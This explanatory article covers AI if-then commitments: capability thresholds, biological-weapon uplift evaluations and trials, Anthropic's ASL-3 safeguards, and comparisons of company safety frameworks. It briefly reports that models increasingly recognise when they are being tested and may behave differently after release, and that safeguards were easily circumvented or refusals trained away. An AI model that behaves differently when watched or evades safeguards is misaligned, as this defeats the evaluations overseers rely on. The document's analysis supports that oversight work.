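# If-then commitments: tying AI development and release to capability evaluations

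## What is an if-then commitment?

An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that if an artificial intelligence (AI) model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place before its development or release can continue. X is usually a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. AI companies began publishing such commitments in September 2023. Several legislatures have since drawn on them, but rules that make a model's release depend on test results are still rare.

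If-then commitments concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Nobody knows what a model can do before testing it, so laws usually identify frontier models by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies regardless of the model's abilities. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a commitment requires stronger safeguards. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, and so whether it has reached that threshold. Safeguards are any measures that lower the risk from a capable model, from filters on users' requests to protection against theft. A company sets out its thresholds, evaluations and safeguards in a frontier safety framework. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a term that was at first the general name for such documents.

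### A worked example

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, examined one in detail in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank. He wrote the commitment himself instead of copying a company's, to keep commercial and legal aims out of it. His example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Some of these can be made without much money or rare materials, but they require expertise that few people have, and hardly any of those people want to use it to make weapons. A model that could stand in for the expert would remove this limit on who can make them.

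Karnofsky's capability threshold, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively until that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In footnotes, he describes someone with a college education but no deep relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and gives more than 10% as an example of a substantial chance. He doesn't specify how much damage counts as catastrophic, but offers the Covid-19 pandemic, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as one point of reference.

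Either companies or regulators could draw that line, but so far companies have mostly done so, and less precisely. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, collected their wordings in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic's threshold was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons. OpenAI's was "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, and Microsoft's was "meaningful uplift". None of these definitions includes a budget or a probability of success, so two careful people could disagree about whether a model qualifies. The evidence for placing the line at amateurs is also open to dispute. Karnofsky acknowledged that experts debate how easily one person could make a biological weapon, and that tight control over DNA synthesis might stop even a well-advised amateur.

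A threshold also needs a baseline against which to measure the help a model gives. OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compared its models with a world without generative AI. The risk that a model adds to what already exists is called marginal risk, and it depends heavily on whether rivals' models count as already existing. If they do, a dangerous model adds little risk once a competitor has released its equal, so every developer can justify a release by pointing to another developer's model. Anthropic (2023) ruled out this argument in the first version of its policy, using a footnote to exclude other companies' language models from the baseline and so avoid a "race to the bottom". But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted in the *International AI Safety Report* that some companies describe the risk they will accept as the increase over what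 existing models and other technologies already pose.

The next step is the evaluation. A conclusive experiment would give determined amateurs basic equipment and the model, then compare how many managed to release a weapon with the number in a control group. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky works down from it to feasible tests. Researchers could set volunteers laboratory tasks that mimic the hardest steps with a harmless substitute, though this is slow and expensive. They could have a human expert play the part of a future model over chat. This doesn't measure an actual model, but it shows where amateurs get stuck, and the transcripts can supply questions for quick automated tests. Or they could simply quiz the model on biology and chemistry, as most developers did in 2024.

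Answering the quiz questions is easier than coaching an amateur through months of laboratory work, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to be a good coach, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous. Even a poor result can mislead, because better prompting, further training or extra tools may bring out an ability that the testers missed. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) concluded that tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, and that decisions based on them need large safety margins. Anthropic included such a margin in its first policy. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) and aimed for a sixfold buffer between the level that would trigger a warning and the level it was worried about.

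Developers run most of these tests on their own unreleased models and interpret the results themselves. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers announced that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

If a model has the capability, Karnofsky's commitment requires two safeguards. The developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting the dangerous advice. It must also store the model so that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Without secure storage, the first safeguard offers little protection, because anyone who has the weights can train away the model's refusals. For the same reason, Karnofsky saw a case for a commitment never to publish the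 weights of a model past the tripwire, but he thought the benefits of open models were large enough to leave the question unsettled.

Evidence that the safeguards against misuse suffice comes from red-teaming, in which a team, which may come from outside the company, tries to extract the forbidden advice and certifies the protections only if it fails. Shortly before Karnofsky wrote, the UK's AI Safety Institute had shown that users could easily get round the protections of the time. Security against theft is harder to certify, because a single weakness can defeat the other protections, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind relied on guidelines from the research organisation RAND. The developer makes the final decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking that decision before release. Five months later, the Future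 of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) faulted company frameworks for sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide.

Finally, a developer that cannot provide the safeguards must delay deploying the model, or even storing it, until it can. In practice this probably means halting development once warning signs appear. A company can promise to halt deployment, development, or both. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

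Karnofsky suggested that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause, which would let a company stop keeping its promise if a rival that does not keep to it is close to building more capable models. A year earlier, in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, METR had drafted a demanding version, which required the developer to first exhaust its other options and then tell its staff, its board and state authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Critics who wanted stricter rules objected in *Taking control* (2023) that companies could break their policies because they worried about competitors, with no oversight to catch them. METR's conditions weaken this objection but do not answer it, because the company alone judges whether it has met them.

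### Where the idea came from

The first company policy, Anthropic's RSP, took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published the general proposal. In it, Anthropic credited the framework to the researcher Paul Christiano and to ARC Evals, as METR was then called. Anthropic also promised to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build more capable models exceeded its ability to make them safe. METR's proposal listed five components of a good policy. Four of them (limits, protections, evaluation and response) match the pieces of Karnofsky's example. The fifth is accountability, meaning that outsiders can verify that the company does what it promised and can criticise changes.

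METR presented voluntary policies as a first step that safety-minded companies could take themselves, not as a substitute for regulation. It expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. A month after publication, METR clarified its wording on this point because readers worried that it was offering company policies in place of laws. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, took the same position and added that he would have significant reservations about the policies if he thought they made regulation harder to pass.

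Other companies soon adopted the scheme. OpenAI published a test version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind had a Frontier Safety Framework by mid-2024. Karnofsky credits the name "if-then commitments" to an earlier paper by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, which used it for commitments companies should make immediately, "to bridge the time until regulations are complete".

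If-then commitments became part of an international pledge on 21 May 2024, when sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* at a summit in Seoul. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company mitigated them. Companies were to set these thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risk below the thresholds. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the pledge in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and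 Middle East* (2024), and said that regulation would obviously have to accompany it.

Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, only twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, although this was the easiest of the Seoul promises to keep and to check. The eight without one included all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). METR, in its running list *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also names Mistral AI of France among the companies without a framework, and notes that IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices.

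### Why people who disagreed could support it

Karnofsky did not himself think that conditional promises were the best response to the danger. If everyone shared his views, he wrote in *We're not ready* (2023), the world would pause frontier AI development immediately. But many people thought such risks far-fetched. Some expected safety research to keep up, and others cared more about the United States staying ahead of other countries. Few of them would back a halt now, yet all of them could back a halt under stated conditions. Someone who believes the dangerous capability is decades away expects the promise to cost little beyond some testing, while someone who expects it next year sees strong safeguards coming soon. (Karnofsky disclosed in the same post that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

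The policies were also useful for planning. A company that has promised certain protections by the time its models reach a certain level of capability knows what to build and roughly when it will need it. Anthropic reported that its security and safety teams had to hire faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next level.

METR made the same appeal to both camps, saying that development would stop where danger appeared and continue where it did not, "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" That condition matters because people can accept "if X, then Y" without agreeing on what would show that X has happened. When a test is inconclusive, people who already disagreed about how near the danger is will disagree about how to interpret the result.

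People who thought the danger was near also objected to the burden of proof. *Taking control* complained that the scheme presumes a model is safe until someone proves otherwise, which is a poor presumption if the first proof could be a catastrophe. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wanted to reverse it for powerful models by requiring the developer to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk stays within acceptable limits. Christiano partly agreed. He guessed that very good policies might cut the risk tenfold, but thought it reasonable to object to calling a private company "responsible" if it causes a 1% risk of extinction.

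According to Karnofsky, if-then commitments suit sudden, discrete disasters that safeguards can prevent. Where harm builds up through many small incidents, he thought it might be better to notice problems and react to them than to set a threshold in advance.

### Three strengths of commitment

Commitments of the form "if X, then Y, and wait" can differ greatly in how strongly they bind a company. In the weakest form, the company makes the promise itself, sets the threshold, runs the test, judges the safeguards and can rewrite the whole document. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had gone through nine versions by July 2026, and the fifth, from February 2026, replaced the company's original promise to pause. Public criticism, staff and customers may make such a change harder, but no regulator has to approve it.

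A stronger form is a legal duty to publish a framework and follow it. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that includes how they define and assess their capability thresholds. The company still chooses its thresholds, but breaking its own published rule now breaks the law. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for this statute, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

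In the strongest form, the law forbids a developer to release a model, or to continue training it, until its safeguards meet a standard set by someone other than the company. This needs a public body able to judge the evidence, or an outside examiner whose judgement the law accepts. Supporters of if-then commitments disagreed about how soon to work toward this. In 2024, Karnofsky thought it was probably too early to require specific commitments by law, and imagined that tested practices might be ready for formal standards, and then regulation, in about two years. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wanted governments to prepare immediately to license the development of exceptionally capable models, and to halt it in response to worrying capabilities.

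## Can a test show that a model has crossed a threshold?

Before a law can hold back a model until its safeguards meet an outside standard, someone has to show that the model needs them. Analysts first describe how a model could contribute to a disaster (a threat model) and choose the level of ability at which the danger becomes serious. Testers then design a test that is practical to run before release and score the model on it. Finally, the developer or a regulator decides what the score means. Each step involves judgement, and a mistake at any of them affects the decision.

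### From a threat to a threshold

By late 2024 three companies had published fairly detailed thresholds but had explained little about how they chose them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, gave his reasoning for six capabilities that could serve as thresholds. Each capability had to be linked to a plausible threat, require safeguards that are hard to build, and be something that models might be able to do fairly soon. He also looked for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. He paired each capability with what he called a limit eval, the hardest test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so.

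| Tripwire capability | Hardest practical test |
|---|---|
| Advising a non-expert on how to make and release a chemical or biological weapon | Amateurs use the model to attempt safe laboratory tasks that are as hard as the real ones |
| Raising several moderately resourced state weapons programmes to the level of a top expert team in 2023 | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that normally take top experts |
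| Raising a moderately resourced state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services | Operators typical of such a state use the model to attack organisations that have agreed to it |
| Finding or exploiting valuable software vulnerabilities dramatically faster | Vulnerability researchers get early access, and testers measure whether they find more |
| Making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective | Persuasion experts use the model to try to beat the best known cost per changed vote |
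| Doing the work of a top AI company's main research teams at similar cost, or dramatically speeding up AI progress in some other way | The model attempts tasks from real AI research jobs, and developers watch for faster progress overall |

Some of these tests resemble the real danger much more closely than others. Breaking into a company that has agreed to the test takes much the same actions as breaking into one that hasn't, but testers can't let an amateur finish making a weapon.

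The thresholds also depend on how the rest of the world would respond. Karnofsky pointed out that a model that is very good at fraud might do less damage than expected, because banks would react to the first cases by investing in detection. A model that finds software flaws quickly might mostly help the people who fix them, and he thought the case for the two cyber tripwires was probably weaker than the case for some of the others. Nobody had yet published an in-depth threat model for any of the six tripwires.

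### From a threshold to a score

Limit evals are slow and expensive, so developers have mostly relied on easier tests. Those tests can be reassuring only while models do badly on them.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed eight developers' biological tests for the research group Epoch AI. By 2025, models had rapidly approached the maximum score on most of the public benchmarks (standard sets of questions) and clearly outscored human experts. Models could still improve on one benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about troubleshooting laboratory work. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas. Yet OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of them on their own specialities, according to a researcher from a later laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026). Once every new model does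 well on a test, the score can't distinguish the safe models from the dangerous ones.

A benchmark can also measure the wrong thing. Ho and Berg describe one in which the question-writers insert an error into a published laboratory protocol and the model has to find it. A real attacker could look up the correct protocol. Written questions also leave out the physical work and the need for a well-equipped laboratory. For an untrained person, the main barrier is often skill rather than knowledge, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a pilot experiment with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Developers are still trying to make benchmarks more like real laboratory work. In November 2026 OpenAI published a benchmark of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*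 explains that benchmarks built on images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work.

Weak elicitation, a failure to draw out everything a model can do, makes scores too low. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer. Those who had AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. But the models working alone often did better than the novices using them. It isn't obvious which score a safety decision should use. The assisted novice is closer to the threat most companies describe, but the model's own score matters more if attackers learn to prompt well or somebody builds a tool that prompts for them.

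Such tools may arrive after testing ends. METR notes that outside developers can take months to build the software that makes a new model more useful. Further training can have the same effect, and Bengio and colleagues report that gains in ability increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. A pre-release score therefore measures only what the model could do at the time of testing, with the tools the testers had. Models also increasingly show signs of recognizing when they are being tested. This makes a result below the threshold weaker evidence, because the models may behave differently once released.

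### What errors do to a rule

The following numbers are invented, as an illustration. Suppose that 5% of new frontier models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but also wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous, and the test flags 40 of them and misses 10. It also flags 95 of the 950 safe models. The chance that a flagged model really is dangerous is

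40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30%.

The test clears 865 models, of which 10 are dangerous, or about 1.2%.

A rule that stopped every flagged release would stop more than two safe models for each dangerous one, and developers would have some grounds to complain. It would also let through a fifth of the dangerous models, each certified as safe. How much these errors matter depends on what a flag leads to. A 30% chance of mass casualties easily justifies filtering questions about weapons, but it is harder to say whether it justifies halting a product for a year.

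Adding a safety margin changes how often these errors occur. Suppose a test with a lower bar for raising a flag catches 96% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 30% of safe ones.

| | Models flagged, out of 1,000 | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 135 | 30% | 1.2% |
| Test with a safety margin | 333 | 14% | 0.3% |
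| Original test, if half of all models are dangerous | 450 | 89% | 18% |

The margin catches eight more dangerous models and stops 190 more safe ones, or about 24 safe models for each additional dangerous one. It is worth having if releasing a dangerous model does more than 24 times as much harm as wrongly stopping a safe one. This condition is easily met if the dangerous model would cause a pandemic and the safe one would only be delayed briefly.

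The last row matters more as models improve. The test is as accurate as before, but a clean result now leaves an 18% chance that the model is dangerous. Nobody knows what share of models are dangerous, and there is no record of past disasters to estimate it from. Real errors also don't average out as they do in the example, because successive models resemble each other and developers reuse their tests. A test that misses a danger in one model will probably miss it in the next.

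### Why Anthropic acted without proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards it had never used. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model had reached the company's threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds build weapons of mass destruction.

Anthropic's policy did not require a finding that the model had crossed the threshold. The stricter safeguards also applied if Anthropic had not yet established that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic had established that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below, but warned that models in the near future might be different. Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on the key tests, and Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3.

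In one of those tests, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. None of the other six developers in the institute's comparison had reported a trial of this kind.

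It was still a test of written plans, and outsiders could not interpret the scores. Ho and Berg note that Anthropic had set one of its danger levels at five times the score of the internet-only group, which scored 25%. That put the level at 125%, which no model could have reached if the scale stopped at 100%. Anthropic had published neither the scale nor the rubric. It could have published the range of possible scores without giving much help to a terrorist, though some secrecy makes sense for a test about weapons.

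Ho and Berg concluded that the industry's tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. They also concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3, because the tests left the danger plausible. These findings are compatible because the decision under Anthropic's policy depended only on whether the company could rule the danger out.

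The safeguards were fairly narrow. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, monitored users' questions and the model's answers and blocked a limited class of weapons-related content. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems, since stealing the weights would require moving a very large file. Anthropic expected the classifiers to block some legitimate questions by mistake and to add moderately to its computing costs. It said it might remove or relax the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

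### What the laboratory trial found

Written plans could not settle whether a novice with a model could do the work. The best published evidence is a randomised trial that Anthropic supported and that ran from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants received no training in techniques and had to work out for themselves how to complete five tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product.

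The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Experts and practised forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

Some results suggested that the models helped with parts of the work. Of the people who had them, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with the models somewhat lowering a novice's chances of success or more than doubling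 them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the organisation that ran the trial, describes the results as a positive trend.

So few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of showing a significant effect if the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. The trial may also have been easier or harder than a real attempt. The researchers made the work easier than it would be for a terrorist by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some tasks, and not asking anyone to join the steps into one continuous project. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture, and a determined attacker could work for longer than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

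People disagreed about why the models had helped so little. Some thought the result confirmed that laboratory work depends on know-how that text can't convey. Both groups had, after all, rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested these explanations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, using the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They looked at the DNA task, where participants first had to choose the right fragments from a list, which takes no manual skill.

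In the original analysis, 56 of the participants with AI models had chosen correctly but only 12 went on to succeed, which suggested that the rest had failed at the hands-on work. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41% (12 of 29), instead of 21% (12 of 56). The models had often given incorrect advice, though Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that some of the people misled by it might have failed in the laboratory anyway. Their reanalysis also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They infer that a new trial could find a larger effect, but this has not yet been measured.

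Bad advice from the chatbots was part of the problem, so the 2025 result is much weaker evidence about the models on sale at the end of 2026. The trial would be more reassuring if manual skill had been the only obstacle, because better chatbots would then have made little difference and the result would stay informative for years.

### The grey zone

Anthropic's tests could not establish whether the risk from its models was low or high. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) calls this grey zone a "zone of ambiguity" and gives it as one reason for rewriting the policy. The models passed most of the biological tests that Anthropic could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they were safe. But passing those tests was not strong evidence that the models were dangerous, and the laboratory trial left the question open.

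The grey zone is a bigger obstacle for governments than for a company. Anthropic could act on its own doubt because it was spending its own money and restricting its own product. It had also hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence to persuade other companies and governments to require the same safeguards, but it found that its internal uncertainty made for "a weak external case". A legislator who wants to impose costs on a whole industry has to answer opponents who can cite a large randomised trial with no significant effect. Supporters can reply that the trial was small for its purpose and tested old models. Both descriptions are accurate, so the trial did not settle the disagreement about the danger.

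Waiting for a better study may leave society exposed, but governments that act before the data are conclusive may entrench measures that don't work. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma.

Better studies are also slow. The trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, while companies typically plan to release a model a few days to a few weeks after training ends. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and the results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. METR's author thinks a shortage of people who can run such studies is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than one of the leading biology benchmarks. The author proposes running large trials about twice a year, with quick tests for each model in between. Some models would then be on the market for months before anyone knew how much they help. That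 may be tolerable if the developer can tighten the safeguards afterwards, but it doesn't work for a release that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.

The same uncertainty now also applies to a higher threshold. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that its 2025 models had been well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. WDBO quotes the company as finding that, for its current models, "the evidence is no longer certain". Sophisticated users start with much of the skill that the novices in the trial lacked, and they are harder to study because researchers would have to recruit teams of experts and find a way to measure success at something nobody has done before.

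Claims that a model is safe can be disputed outside biology too. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. It gave METR access to unpublished material to check the argument. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion and had significant problems with analytical rigour. This does not show that the models are dangerous, so this case also remains in the grey zone.

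### Is doubt enough?

Supporters of if-then commitments can fairly reply that a commitment can take effect when a developer can no longer show that a model is safe, even if no one has proved it dangerous. Karnofsky proposed something similar for models that do well on limit evals. Such a model might still lack the dangerous ability, but developers would have no practical way left to check, so he thought they should arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has the ability and act accordingly. ASL-3 shows that a company can work this way. Anthropic put the safeguards in place, kept selling the model, and reported nine months later that the cost had been reasonable and that it had kept improving the protections. METR's author adds that classifiers of this kind probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that waits for proof of danger before starting won't have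 them ready in time.

ASL-3 is a favourable example, though, because its safeguards were affordable. Karnofsky excluded such safeguards from his scheme, arguing that a developer should adopt any quick, inexpensive precaution as soon as the risk seems even somewhat plausible, with no clear need for a threshold. If-then commitments are for safeguards that are very expensive or take years to prepare. For these safeguards, acting on doubt may mean stopping work, possibly for a long time, and in the numerical illustration most of the models stopped would be safe. A trigger based on doubt is therefore easiest to defend for inexpensive safeguards, which have the least need for a formal commitment.

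Doubt also stops being informative once every new frontier model passes the quick tests, because every one then sets off the trigger. In the illustration, a test that flags all 1,000 models misses none of the dangerous ones, but a flagged model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, the same as before the test. The rule then becomes a standing requirement for all frontier models. That may be good policy, and people who think developers should bear the burden of proof would welcome it. But sceptics no longer get the bargain that made conditional promises attractive to them.

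A law would also have to specify who decides whether there is doubt that a model is below the threshold, and what evidence would resolve it. In 2025 Anthropic made that decision itself, and a less cautious company could have concluded from the same scores that its model was below the threshold. METR's author recommends deciding before a test which results should lead to which safeguards, and gives a gain of 15 percentage points in a future trial as an example of a result with clearer implications for policy. When Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections, it said it might lift them if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold, but it did not name a test result that would show this.

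## What have AI companies promised, and what did they do?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all judge their own models and safeguards, but they differ in what they promise to do next. The table compares Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026).

| | Risks and thresholds | Required past the threshold | Promise to stop | Who decides | Ways to depart from it |
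|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement; High and Critical levels for each | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Yes, at Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Weaker safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them |
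| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, loss of human control; a lower "tracked" level for some | Safeguards and secure storage, plus a safety case at the higher level | Release waits until the remaining risk is "acceptable" | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Counting what rivals' models can already do; weighing the benefits of open release |
| Meta | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control; a model that would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe | Safeguards that Meta has defined, put in place and validated | Implied, because work continues once the safeguards are ready | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | No fixed set of tests |
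| Anthropic | Weapons of mass destruction, automated AI research | ASL-3 safeguards for models that might help novices build such weapons | Replaced in February 2026 | Anthropic, with outside review of some risk reports | Revising the policy |

OpenAI's text is the closest of the four to a classic if-then commitment. It rates a model High if the model makes a known danger significantly worse, and Critical if it could create a new kind of threat. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, and its rule was to "halt further development" until it had.

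OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. Before doing so, it must confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind's exception is looser. The company can consider rivals' models whenever it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it doesn't promise to announce that it has done so. Google argues that some protections do little for society unless the whole industry adopts them, but acting on this reasoning risks the race to the bottom that Anthropic's first policy was meant to avoid.

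To address misuse, Google requires safeguards against harmful requests only before a model's external release, so it can keep using and training the model internally without them. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI staff member welcomed the new "tracked" levels, which trigger precautions earlier, and a higher security standard. But the reviewer noted that Google doesn't explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

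Meta's revision made one part of its framework stricter and another vaguer. Under the earlier version, a model crossed the threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model that made such a scenario much easier to carry out might not have counted. Meta also wrote in that version's introduction that it would "stop development" if it could not mitigate a critical risk. In the corresponding sentence of the new version, Meta promises only to implement a listed set of measures.

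Among the other large developers, METR found conditions for halting development in Microsoft's framework, but none in Amazon's or xAI's.

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. It also covers manipulation and loss of control, and it applies to smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The newer document's top cyber tier repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical almost word for word, but it commits OpenAI to not deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high, whereas the Preparedness Framework would have OpenAI halt development. OpenAI names the newer document as the framework that California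 law obliges it to follow, so the state may be unable to enforce OpenAI's strongest promise, which is to halt development.

### How the frameworks score

In the most detailed grading so far, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI compared twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria and published a quotation and their reasoning for every score. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

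They also calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best practice on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks (setting limits and measuring against them) | 17% | 39% |

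Governance has the widest gap. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Companies could probably close this gap faster than the others, because they can borrow practices from other industries and appoint a risk officer without a scientific breakthrough.

Analysing risks is harder, and even the companies' best practices combined would score only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept. Aviation and nuclear power define this as the probability of a specific amount of harm, but AI companies mostly use words such as "severe" or "acceptable", as Google's 2026 framework still does. Without a more measurable limit, an outsider can't show that a release broke the promise. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed, and their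 plans for preventing loss of control mostly described research still to be done.

Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, so a low score doesn't mean that a company is careless in practice, and a company could score well while ignoring its own document. They checked mainly whether a commitment was present, and much less how good it was. The criteria come from an earlier proposal led by one of the paper's authors, Siméon Campos, and someone who thinks nuclear power is the wrong model for software would choose different ones. The scores are also a year old, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since replaced the documents the researchers graded.

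The Future of Life Institute, whose index covers companies' conduct as well as their documents, reached a similar ranking in summer 2026. Anthropic was first overall and led five of six areas, while OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran more kinds of tests and worked with more outside testers. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek received failing grades. Anthropic kept its lead a few months after replacing its promise to pause, so first place in the index shows only that a company is doing better than its rivals.

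### Whether companies kept their earlier pledges

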